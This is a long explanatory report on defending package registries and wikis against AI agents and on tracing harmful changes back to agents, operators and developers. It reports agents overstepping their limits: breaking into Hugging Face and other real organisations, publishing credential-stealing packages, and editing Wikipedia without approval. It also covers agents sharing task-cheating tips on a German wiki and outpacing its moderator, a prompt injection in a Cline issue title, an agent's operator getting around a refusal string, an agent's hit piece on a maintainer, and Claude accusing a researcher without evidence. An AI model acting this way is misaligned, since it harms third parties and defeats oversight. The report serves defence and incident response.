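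For more control, users can use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a checksum for each file. The installer rejects anything that differs. This protects users until they update the lock file. If they update it an hour after a malicious release, they may lock in the malware, so it makes sense to combine a lock file with a cooldown.

### Holding new releases and closing old ones

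A registry can also build the delay into publishing. With npm's staged publishing, nobody can install a new version until an owner of the package approves it with a second authentication factor. A thief who has only a publishing token can upload malware but cannot release it. This would probably have stopped an attack like the one on LiteLLM if the maintainers had required approval and looked at what they were approving. PyPI plans a similar feature.

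Requiring approval may delay an urgent security fix by only minutes, much less than a three-day cooldown would. The delay can be longer if the project's only maintainer is asleep. People who approve releases every day may also stop checking them.

Staged publishing gives no protection against an attacker who owns the package. Mythos 5 had registered its own PyPI account, so it could have approved its own upload if it could handle the second factor. In practice, "human approval" requires only control of the right device or key, and a registry cannot easily tell whether the approver is human. Compulsory approval would hinder a spammer more, since one script's output would need more than 8,600 approvals a day.

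Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release older than 14 days. One Python release can contain several files, for example for different operating systems, and owners used to be able to add files years later. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added malware to an old, trusted version that many people had pinned. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have done this, probably because attackers had not thought of it.

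The rule would not have affected LiteLLM, whose attackers published new versions, or Mythos 5, which created a new project. But it closes a gap without delaying security fixes, because maintainers can always publish a fix as a new version. It also spares administrators from cleaning up releases that mix safe and unsafe files.

The rule mainly inconveniences maintainers who add files to an existing release when a new version of Python comes out. According to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on Python's forum, 1,295 projects had added a file 14 or more days after a release in roughly a year, and 2,478 had done so after at least one day. A one-day limit would have closed releases to new files sooner but disrupted almost twice as many projects. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had files for Python 3.14 added after more than 14 days.

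The 14-day rule also applied to TestPyPI, a separate site where maintainers rehearse their PyPI releases, often by uploading repeatedly to one old version number. Maintainers soon complained in the forum discussion that the rule had broken their tests.

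## Finding and reverting agent edits on wikis

Package users can wait a few days before installing a new release, but Wikipedia's readers normally see the newest version of an article. Wikipedia therefore depends on finding bad edits soon after they are saved. Volunteers designed most of its defences to stop vandals, spammers and fast scripted bots. An AI agent can get past many of these defences by writing polite paragraphs with citations at a human pace.

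### The checks an edit meets

The first check on an edit is the edit filter, a rule that the software applies when somebody tries to save a page. A filter might check for a known spam link, or for a new account deleting most of an article. It can warn the editor, tag the edit for others to review, or refuse to save it. Filters work against things that volunteers have seen before and can describe exactly. They can catch a phrase that a chatbot tends to leave behind, but not a well-written paragraph with a false claim in it.

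Once an edit is saved, a bot called ClueBot NG scores it and reverts it within seconds if the score is high enough. The bot learned to recognise vandalism from edits that people had labelled. According to its user page, the current setting limits wrong reverts to 0.1% of good edits and catches about 40% of vandalism. An older setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%. These figures are a poor guide to how well the bot catches harmful edits by AI agents, because it learned from insults, nonsense and deleted paragraphs, and an agent's edit usually looks more like the good edits in the training data.

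Other models only help human editors decide which edits to revert. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes ORES, a scoring system that flags doubtful edits. Newer "revert-risk" models estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. They are trained on past reverts, so they will probably miss the kinds of bad edits that editors tend to miss.

Volunteers called patrollers then check recent changes, often starting with those the models flagged. New articles go into a separate review queue, but nobody has to review additions to existing pages. A careful reader is therefore more likely to see an agent's new article than a sentence it adds elsewhere.

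When these checks find an account that keeps causing trouble, an administrator can block it, though its operator may open another.

### How editors caught TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist, the agent that chose which articles to edit, ran on Claude through OpenClaw. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs explained that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it.

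The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's blog, which lists Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the Long Bets article a competent summary, formatted well enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one. The volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March 2026. ForkLog names the editor who first noticed the account as SecretSpectre.

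Accounts differ on how long the agent had been editing before reviewers flagged it. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) say that the account began editing in the first week of March, so it would have been active for less than a week. The agent wrote on its blog that it had been editing "for weeks", and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says the same. The shorter period is more likely, since The Wikipedian gives the most detailed chronology. The reviewers caught the agent by its prose, apparently without help from a filter or bot.

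When editors questioned the account, it soon said it was an AI agent and added a note saying so to its user page. It also promised to take responsibility for checking its sources, but this meant little because an agent loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong. The operator was the person who could have taken responsibility, but the note did not name them.

One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make models like Claude refuse to continue, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

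Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page so they can appeal. A few days later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what it had been for, in case it was still running. The agent replied at length the next day and gave a name for its operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor searched the operator's public code on GitHub and found evidence that somebody had changed the agent's program between the two attempts. Gizmodo reports only that the string didn't work, which fits the second attempt but not the first.

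Any editor can post a refusal string without waiting for an administrator, but it works on one developer's models at most, and only until the operator filters it out. According to Malwarebytes, the agent also wrote a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that described the string and offered ways around it. The agent called the string a prompt injection, which is a fair description. The string might also interrupt a harmless Claude-based tool reading the same page. A block avoids these problems because it works whether or not the agent cooperates.

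### The agent's complaints

After the second attempt, the agent posted a complaint on its talk page under Wikipedia's conduct rules. It said that an editor had been uncivil in calling it a "clanker" (an insult for robots), that the string was harassment, and that questions about its operator were an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint at the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page.

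The agent then complained on its blog, though it conceded that the block itself was fair. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs later told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does when left alone, and it is unclear how much Jacobs was involved in the talk-page complaint.

Jacobs thought the block was an overreaction and objected to the editors' attempts to find out who ran the agent. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* relays his comment to Nieman Lab that the editors seemed "quite disoriented and terrified". He has a point if the articles were accurate, as the agent maintained, but he left the checking to volunteers who had not agreed to do it. The Wikipedian judged that the affair produced far more drama on the talk page than damage to the encyclopedia, though editors still spent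 days on it.

### Which rules apply to an agent

The bot policy was enough to block TomWikiAssist without anyone first judging the quality of its articles. Jacobs could have applied for approval, but he probably would not have received it, because "add important things that are missing" is not a precise task, and writing an article consists almost entirely of context-dependent changes that unsupervised bots are not allowed to make.

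Separate rules cover the text itself. By early March, a guideline barred editors from using a language model to write new articles from scratch. Administrators could also use "speedy deletion", which skips the usual discussion, on obviously AI-generated pages that no human had reviewed. Obvious signs include a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, or references to works that don't exist.

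On 20 March 2026, the English Wikipedia adopted its wider ban on AI-written article text, with exceptions for copyedits to an editor's own writing and for help with translation. Beutler Ink and Gadget Review both give the vote as 40 to 2. Only a tiny share of the site's editors voted, but Wikipedia usually makes its rules through discussions among the editors who choose to take part. Beutler Ink says TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change, since editors had been debating AI text well before it arrived.

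The ban mainly helps editors remove AI-written paragraphs from articles, because they no longer have to show first that the text is wrong. It doesn't make those paragraphs easier to find. An agent that only deletes sentences or adds categories may not be generating article text, in which case its edits fall under the bot policy instead. The ban also applies only to the English edition. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, told Gizmodo that volunteers set these policies and that other language editions were still discussing theirs.

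### Agents that do not announce themselves

On 19 March, the day before the ban, editors reported a second suspected agent at the administrators' noticeboard. The account, HermeneuticMind, was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. A wiki can normally block an internet address as well as an account, but blocking a residential proxy's address doesn't help much, because the next edit comes from another address and the block may affect an innocent household.

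HermeneuticMind stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. The account did not explain itself or complain, so the editors had less work than with TomWikiAssist but learned much less. They had no statement of its purpose and no confirmation that it was an agent. A person pasting in text from a chatbot could have made the same edits.

Editors had been arguing about such accounts since mid-February, in a discussion titled "AI agents are coming". By the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, whatever technology they used. Others replied that the rule was written for fast, high-volume bots, and that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. One editor was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected.

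Both sides may be right, because they are partly answering different questions. The rule gives administrators grounds to block a slow agent once they know about it, but it doesn't help them notice one. The cases of TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind don't show how hard slow agents are to notice, because any list of known agents includes only those that somebody caught.

There is a little evidence that editors miss some agent edits. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation searched its sites after news of rogue agents elsewhere, and on 5 October announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had run. Greig describes these edits as unpublished, but the longer quotations in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) show that the agents did save them, on pages that general readers would not see. Almost all were tests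 in "sandboxes", the practice areas of a wiki.

Patrollers have little reason to worry about odd text in a sandbox, so editors may have seen these edits and ignored them. But a few of the edits were made outside sandboxes and changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation thinks the agents may have been trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Patrollers who look for false statements in articles could easily overlook such a change. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, though it complained about how much effort the investigation took.

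A better way to estimate how much unsupported text gets past the present checks would be to take a random sample of recent additions by new accounts and check their sources. The estimate would include text by both people and agents, since this method would not identify which additions came from agents.

### Recognising AI prose

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to deal with text people were copying from chatbots. Its guide to the signs of AI writing lists habits such as overused phrases and peculiar formatting. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* mentions that in 2025 its staff kept seeing bold words and bulleted lists where an encyclopedia would not use them.

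The guide teaches patrollers what to look for, and people trained this way probably caught TomWikiAssist. Like a public list of an agent's commit habits, it can become outdated as models change, and an operator can give it to an agent with instructions to avoid everything in it. Some people who don't use AI also write in the ways it describes.

Wiki Education runs courses in which students edit Wikipedia, and accounts for about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In 2025, it used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the share flagged rose every term after that.

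That result suggests Pangram rarely mistakes a finished article by a human for AI writing. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran a larger test on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, and Pangram classed all of them as human. Neither test shows how many AI-written articles Pangram misses, because nobody knew which of the other 2,900 articles had involved a chatbot. Pangram also gave Wiki Education free access, so the same test by somebody with no connection to the company would be useful.

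The detector did worse on text that isn't ordinary prose. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits almost as they made them and got 1,406 alerts. Of these, 314 were for live articles, and most of the rest came from practice exercises in sandboxes. Bibliographies and outlines caused false alarms because they mix sentences with citations, headings and fragments. Staff turned off the automatic emails for those exercises and began removing formatting from text before sending it to the detector.

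In a few cases, the detector correctly flagged AI-written text that the student had not generated but had copied into their sandbox from an existing article to work on. Other students said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct their text. Wiki Education found that Grammarly's small corrections never set off the detector, but its more advanced features, which write new text, did.

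Wiki Education's results also depend on its setting. It knows who its students are, can email them and can ask their instructors to step in. AI-written text could be much rarer among edits checked across all of Wikipedia, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Why sources reveal more than style

Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, or about 12, cited works that did not exist, which was fewer than Wiki Education's staff had expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited source was real and relevant but did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

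Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a history of the city's bridges. The book exists and has a chapter on that bridge, but the chapter gives no opening date. A reader who clicks on the citation sees a suitable title and moves on, wrongly confident that the book supports the date. The date might be correct, but nobody can tell from the source.

This kind of error passes most of the other checks. An edit filter has nothing to match, ClueBot NG detects no vandalism, and the speedy-deletion rule's test for invented references would apply to few of these articles. According to News Machines, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that Wikipedia was testing AI tools against fabricated sources. Wiki Education's figures suggest that a tool that only checks whether a source exists would miss most of these errors. To catch them, it would have to compare the sentence with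 the text of the source.

Reading the source also works no matter who wrote the text. An operator can tell an agent to vary its sentences and avoid bold type, but a date that isn't in the cited book will still fail the check. The check also gives honest writers a fair way to respond. When students insisted that they had written a flagged passage themselves, Wiki Education let the text back in if the instructor could vouch for its accuracy and find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors who tried this couldn't do it.

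Reviewing articles this way is slow. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles, and repairing them probably took far longer than writing them had. Some sources are behind paywalls or exist only in print. A detector or a list of stylistic signs is therefore most useful for deciding which articles to check first.

The failures Wiki Education found are serious, but it did not report how often its unflagged articles failed the same check. Human students also cite sources carelessly, so without that comparison we can't tell how much worse the chatbots were.

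After Wiki Education introduced the alerts and new training, 5% of participants set off an alert in a live article in the autumn of 2025. It had expected about 25% from the earlier trend. Wiki Education believes its measures explain the difference, which is plausible, though some students may just have learned to rewrite chatbot text until the detector no longer flagged it.

### Undoing one account's edits

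When editors discover an unapproved agent, they first need to block it so that it can't add more edits while they clean up. The account's public contribution history lists every edit it made. A package registry can't give a victim of malware a similarly complete list of what the malware did. The history covers only that account, so editors also have to look for others that behave in the same way.

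How they undo each edit depends on what has happened to the page since.

| Since the agent's edit | What editors can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has edited the page | Use rollback, which removes the account's latest run of edits in one click | Good edits in the same run disappear too |
| Others have changed different parts | Undo only the agent's edit | Later text may refer to something that is now gone |
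| Others have rewritten the same passage | Repair it by hand | A false claim may survive in somebody else's words |
| The agent created the page | Delete it, shorten it or move it out of public view | A useful article may be lost |

The third case, in which people have since edited the agent's text, is the hardest. A volunteer who tidies the grammar of an agent's paragraph makes it look less like AI writing and attaches a trusted name to it. Reverting to the last version before the agent's edits would remove the bad claim, but also everything other people have added since. Somebody has to compare the versions and trace each claim through the later edits.

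When an account has made hundreds of edits, editors have to choose between reverting them all and checking each one. A small sample can help them decide. If they check the sources in 20 edits and 18 fail, most of the rest are probably bad, and it makes sense to revert everything and let anyone restore the good edits. If only two fail, mass reversion would mostly remove good work. Mistaken reversions are fairly easy to undo because the text stays in the history. MediaWiki's *Help:Sysop deleting and undeleting*, a guide to the software that Wikipedia uses, says that even deleted pages can be restored and that this is an important part of why wikis work. But an editor still has to notice that good work is missing. Reverting can also bring back an old error that the agent had corrected, which matters most in articles about living people.

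Wiki Education staff dealt with the articles one by one. They moved recent work back to the students' sandboxes, and cut older articles down to stubs if the subject deserved an article but the text mostly failed verification. They proposed the worst ones for deletion. Under Wikipedia's rules, any editor can stop such a deletion by objecting, and other editors did so for several articles even though the text was wholly made up. An organisation that knows its own participants' articles are bad may therefore still have to argue for removing them.

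Editors have occasionally written a special rule for one account's output. In 2015, they found that an administrator called Neelix had created tens of thousands of redirects (pages that send a reader from one title to another), many of them useless. Discussing each one would have taken years, so for a time administrators could delete any they thought would obviously fail a discussion. A similar rule could work for an agent that had created thousands of pages with the same fault.

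Volunteers can review many simple pages this way. In May 2023, reviewers of new pages completed 23,851 reviews in a drive to clear a backlog of redirects, according to a newsletter posted on Wikipedia's *User talk:AssumeGoodWraith*. The queue reached zero but soon began growing again. If a redirect takes 30 seconds to check, the whole drive took about 200 hours. At five minutes per citation, an article with 20 citations would take 100 minutes to check, and the same number of these articles would take almost 40,000 hours.

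### Clean-up on a wiki with one moderator

Most wikis have far fewer defenders than Wikipedia. DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by the agents, while ICT Business reports nearly 17,000.

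Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator of a German wiki noticed the spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, but that is when outside researchers worked out what had happened.

On 19 June, the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ". For the next few days, the agents added roughly 400 pages daily, and the moderator managed to remove only about 100. The agents' edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks. The moderator's deletions do not seem to have stopped the agents. Nolan reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the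 researchers took as a sign that its staff had stepped in.

The moderator could not keep up by deleting pages while anyone could still create them, because the agents worked four times as fast. Closing the wiki to new edits would have been better, if the host allowed it, and would have inconvenienced almost nobody on a site with two edits a year. The moderator could then have restored a backup from April, if one existed, and lost almost nothing. This would not suit a busy wiki, where restoring a two-month-old backup would erase thousands of good edits.

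It would also be wise to save a copy of the affected pages and logs first. By the time the researchers investigated, the moderator had deleted much of the evidence.

A much smaller intrusion can be harder to spot. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, about ten a month, leaving links to help one another. Reverting 30 edits takes minutes, but someone has to notice them first.

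### Copies that a revert does not reach

Reverting an edit changes one page on one site. Reboot's *Where Algorithmic Transparency Meets Community* points out that search engines show text from Wikipedia in their results. Search engines may keep showing an old version until they next update. Web archives keep old versions on purpose, so anyone can still read TomWikiAssist's article on Long Bets there, even though editors have turned it into a redirect.

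Copies can also remain on Wikipedia after a revert. Somebody may have translated the article for another language edition, which the English revert doesn't affect. The students who copied AI-written sections into their sandboxes could have put them back into an article after the original was removed.

False claims can also spread through language models. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, a Wikipedia article, cites the writer Stephen Harrison as saying that every large language model up to 2023 had trained on parts of the encyclopedia. If a developer collects training text while a false claim is online, a later revert doesn't remove the claim from that copy. One sentence may have no effect on a model, but the same error repeated across many articles and mirror sites is more likely to affect it.

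The copies can also make the error harder to remove from Wikipedia. If a news site repeats a false date from a Wikipedia article, an editor may later cite the news site in good faith to put the date back. The date then has a real source that contains it, so it would pass the check that caught Wiki Education's bad articles. An editor who suspects this has to check whether the claim appeared first in the source or on Wikipedia.

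## Tracing a change to an agent, its operator and its developer

A wiki's page history shows an editor which account added a false claim and when. The editor can then revert the edit and block the account, but still doesn't know whether a person or an agent was using the account, who gave the agent its task, or which company's model the agent ran on.

### Account, run, operator and model

Tracing a harmful change can mean identifying the agent, its operator, its developer or the particular run that made the change. A run is a single session in which an agent works on a task. Several runs may share an account, one operator may start hundreds of runs, and thousands of operators may use the same model.

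| To identify | Useful evidence | Who usually has it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Commits, edits, uploads and their times | Anyone, from the public history | Stolen or shared passwords and tokens |
| The agent run | The agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, in order | The operator, and sometimes the developer | Several runs using one account |
| The operator | Sign-up details, internet addresses, files on the operator's machine | The hosting site and the operator | False names, proxies, other people's computers |
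| The model | The agent's settings, records of requests to the model | The operator and the developer | The agent's own claims, or a switch between models |

In the July attack on myNetwork, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute and the developer was Anthropic. The student who argued with the agent could see only two GitHub accounts with invented names. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, the developer may have no record of the run.

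### What public records showed about Cline

Public records can reveal a lot about an account even after its owner has deleted things. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, on npm. The next day, an investigator asked Claude to find out who was responsible, using a security research framework by Gadi Evron, Daniel Cuthbert and colleagues. The published log, *Claude Code transcript*, shows how much such a search can recover and how it can lead investigators to accuse the wrong person.

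Claude started several agents to search different sources, and they collected 2,962 pieces of evidence. One source was GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. It showed that on 28 January an account called glthub-actions, with an "l" where "github" has an "i", opened an issue in Cline's repository. The title contained a prompt injection aimed at the Claude-based agent that sorted the project's issues. Less than six minutes later, the title became "user error", but the archive still had the original.

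That title referred to a commit by its identifier, a string that Git calculates from the commit's contents. The commit came from the attacker's fork of Cline. GitHub keeps such commits available through the original repository even after somebody deletes the fork, so the investigation recovered this one and three others. However, the commit's address can mislead people, because it makes the commit look like part of Cline's code although no maintainer had accepted it.

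The recovered commits would have downloaded a script from another GitHub page, which no longer existed. GH Archive does not record that kind of page, and the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages, had no copy. The investigators therefore knew where the script had been but not what it did.

Claude nevertheless wrote in its first report that the security researcher who had discovered and disclosed the flaw had also published the unauthorised package, as a demonstration. It saved this conclusion in a file marked "confirmed". It also wrote that Cline had ignored the researcher's warnings for 47 days. When the investigator asked how it knew about the warnings, Claude admitted that its only source was the researcher's blog.

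The researcher then got in touch and said that two of the test accounts in the report were theirs, but glthub-actions was not. Claude had only the researcher's word for this, but its summary had offered no evidence that the researcher controlled that account. Claude changed its conclusion, now saying that an unknown attacker was responsible and had probably copied the method from the researcher's public tests. The tests were public from 2 January and the account first appeared on 26 January, so the attacker could have seen them, but the dates don't prove that they did. It also remained unclear whether the same person had published the package.

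An AI tool can save a maintainer days of searching, and the commits it recovers are easy to check. Identifying the person behind an account needs much more care. In this case, the mistake was discovered because the accused person replied, so it makes sense to contact a suspect before publishing their name.

### MJ Rathbun and its operator

Activity records can also suggest whether software was running an account. MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, used its blog to attack Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer. Shambaugh had closed the agent's pull request because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked up his past work and personal information. Its 1,100-word post blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition, and presented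 invented details as facts. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

The agent later apologised, but it kept sending pull requests to other projects, and nobody knew who ran it. Shambaugh thought it was impossible in practice to find the operator's computer, because anyone can run OpenClaw at home without registering.

Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published its attack on him about eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that the agent chose to attack him, because an operator needs only a moment to send an instruction. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary on Shambaugh's post, thought that an OpenClaw agent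 might do this by itself, but that an operator could also easily make it do so.

The agent's own account did not help identify its operator. In one comment, it said both that its operator had told it not to waste time arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh gave this little weight.

He invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove that the agent was theirs, they would have to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test is sensible because it doesn't require a name, but it proves only that someone controls the account now, not that they are telling the truth about what they previously told the agent to do.

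Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the operator and posted an explanation on the agent's blog. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh, they said they had not asked for the attack or read it before publication, and usually sent the agent only five to ten words at a time. When the agent told them about the criticism, they replied, "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days.

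The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company had a record of everything the agent did. It may be impossible to tell from outside which model wrote the post.

The operator published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when that instruction had appeared. A dated history of the file would have helped to separate the operator's instructions from the agent's additions. Shambaugh had asked to see one, but the operator shared only a single version.

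Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent had acted alone, he cited how quickly it had researched and written its long posts, and how much their style differed from the operator's. For example, the operator used curly apostrophes and the agent used straight ones. But the operator was anonymous, had reasons to play down their role, and could have invented the personality file.

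These odds are one person's judgement, and he was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence on each side. Even the 5% is reasonable. A Tsinghua University study he cites attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, to people posing as bots, though it is unclear how many of them were simply prompting an agent.

Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less than people think, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the people attacked, but the degree of autonomy matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack. If the operator ordered the post, the main problem is the operator. If an ordinary-looking personality file was enough to prompt it, many other operators may have agents that would do the same.

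### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Developers sometimes have evidence that neither the victims nor the public can see. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, including the one in which Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI.

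Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. They got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Even if the company had spotted the intrusions, it could easily have taken the four runs for one persistent human attacker. The transcripts showed how many runs there were, which model they used and what Anthropic had asked them to do.

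However, the first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

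The four incidents involved seven runs, so a developer searching for such runs has the same base-rate problem as a maintainer looking for one bad commit, on a far larger scale. Anthropic had evidence of the January incident for about seven months before recognizing it. It was also investigating its own conduct, partly with its own model. METR's agreement is a useful check on this because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets METR question staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the 1,022-page transcript of the PyPI run.

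In these cases, Anthropic was both operator and developer. It may have far less information about agents its customers run, depending on what it stores and for how long.

### The wrong package and the right one

Anthropic's July report did not name the package that Mythos 5 had published. The security company Aikido identified a likely match, anthropickit, which was uploaded to PyPI on 14 June. It stole keys and passwords during installation, much as Anthropic had described. Corgea, another security company, called the match highly plausible but warned that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

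Corgea was right to add the warning, but part of its analysis was circular. The anthropickit package used a library that it did not list as a requirement, so it could fail to steal anything on a machine that did not already have that library. Corgea played down this weakness because Anthropic had said that the package in its own report ran on 15 systems, but that was evidence about anthropickit only if the two packages were the same.

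On 6 September, a person called Boyd told an online group that tracks AI agents that the package was probably mlflow-ui, which Boyd had found using AI. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), describes checking this against two public records. A database of PyPI downloads showed 19 downloads of mlflow-ui with the standard installer on 18 July, close to Anthropic's figure of 15 systems. PyPI's public log showed that the project was created that day and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes.

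Hakan reports that Boyd was right. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, now attributes mlflow-ui to Anthropic's agent. So the upload happened five days before Anthropic began its review. Eighteen minutes is also less than a third of the hour Anthropic first gave. None of this shows who uploaded anthropickit.

The package's download count and time online were better clues than its behaviour, because many malicious packages steal passwords during installation, but very few have about 15 downloads and disappear within an hour. These clues alone still could not have shown that an Anthropic agent was behind the account.

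The package's description pointed to innocent people. Hacktron's *mlflow-ui@2.7.3* (2026) notes that the package listed "MLflow Community" as its author and linked to the real MLflow project, a popular tool for developing AI models. Whoever uploads a package can enter any author and link they like.

Speculation can also affect possible victims. Anthropic had not named the security company whose credentials the package stole. The day after the July report, Sharma (2026) announced in *Anthropic Incident* that the company was not StepSecurity, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing.

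### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion worked together, unlike Anthropic's runs, which makes it much harder to say which run was responsible. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no access to the public internet, but they could use Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's research network. Many runs had originally used the same login for it.

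The agents began using this store as a message board. On 10 July, one agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the store. The next day, another agent tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing a password or key for the company's internal systems. Agents in other runs repeated the trick, shared what they had obtained and used it to get further in. Eventually, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers.

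OpenAI traced the main part of the break-in to one agent running on the research model, but agents on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a server and copied private data. On 19 July, agents on another model regained control of Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left there. One run might find a login, another work out how to use it and a third take the data. An investigator can then say what each run contributed, but there may be no single run responsible for the whole break-in.

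It was also hard to trace the activity back to OpenAI. The agents used the accounts of real Hugging Face users, an account at another company's storage service, and someone else's application running on the cloud service Modal. They sent commands to the compromised servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. An investigator who followed these connections would have reached other victims first.

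Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had got any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the storage account, where they found Hugging Face login details. Hugging Face had already noticed the theft and replaced two of these logins. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Together, the logins, storage account and server name made the connection hard to dismiss. The matching logins alone could have meant that two attackers had found the same leak.

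OpenAI could probably have caught the agents sooner. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff decided they did not need to stop it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had important evidence but did not understand it at first. Giving each run its own login would make such investigations easier, because when many runs share one, the logs alone may not show which run did what.

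### Acting without a name

Maintainers and administrators can do most of the urgent work before anyone knows who was responsible. PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui without knowing that it came from a test at Anthropic. Hugging Face began replacing stolen logins before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. Shambaugh closed a pull request for breaking his project's rules, which applied no matter who ran the agent. A project can also block an account, cancel its access and warn users based only on what the account did.

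Before cleaning up, maintainers should save the raw text, commit identifiers, account names and exact times with time zones. Account numbers help too, because people can change their usernames. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, so the public could still see what it had done. If a site has to remove dangerous files, it can keep a private copy for investigators.

A maintainer can then send this evidence to the hosting site, which may be able to connect several accounts to one person. If the maintainer has reason to suspect a particular model, its developer may be able to search for the account name or the time of an attack, which is much easier than looking for bad behaviour in general. A profile saying that an agent runs on Claude is a reason to ask Anthropic, but not proof that it does. The hosting site and the developer can both act on the report without making the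 operator's name public.

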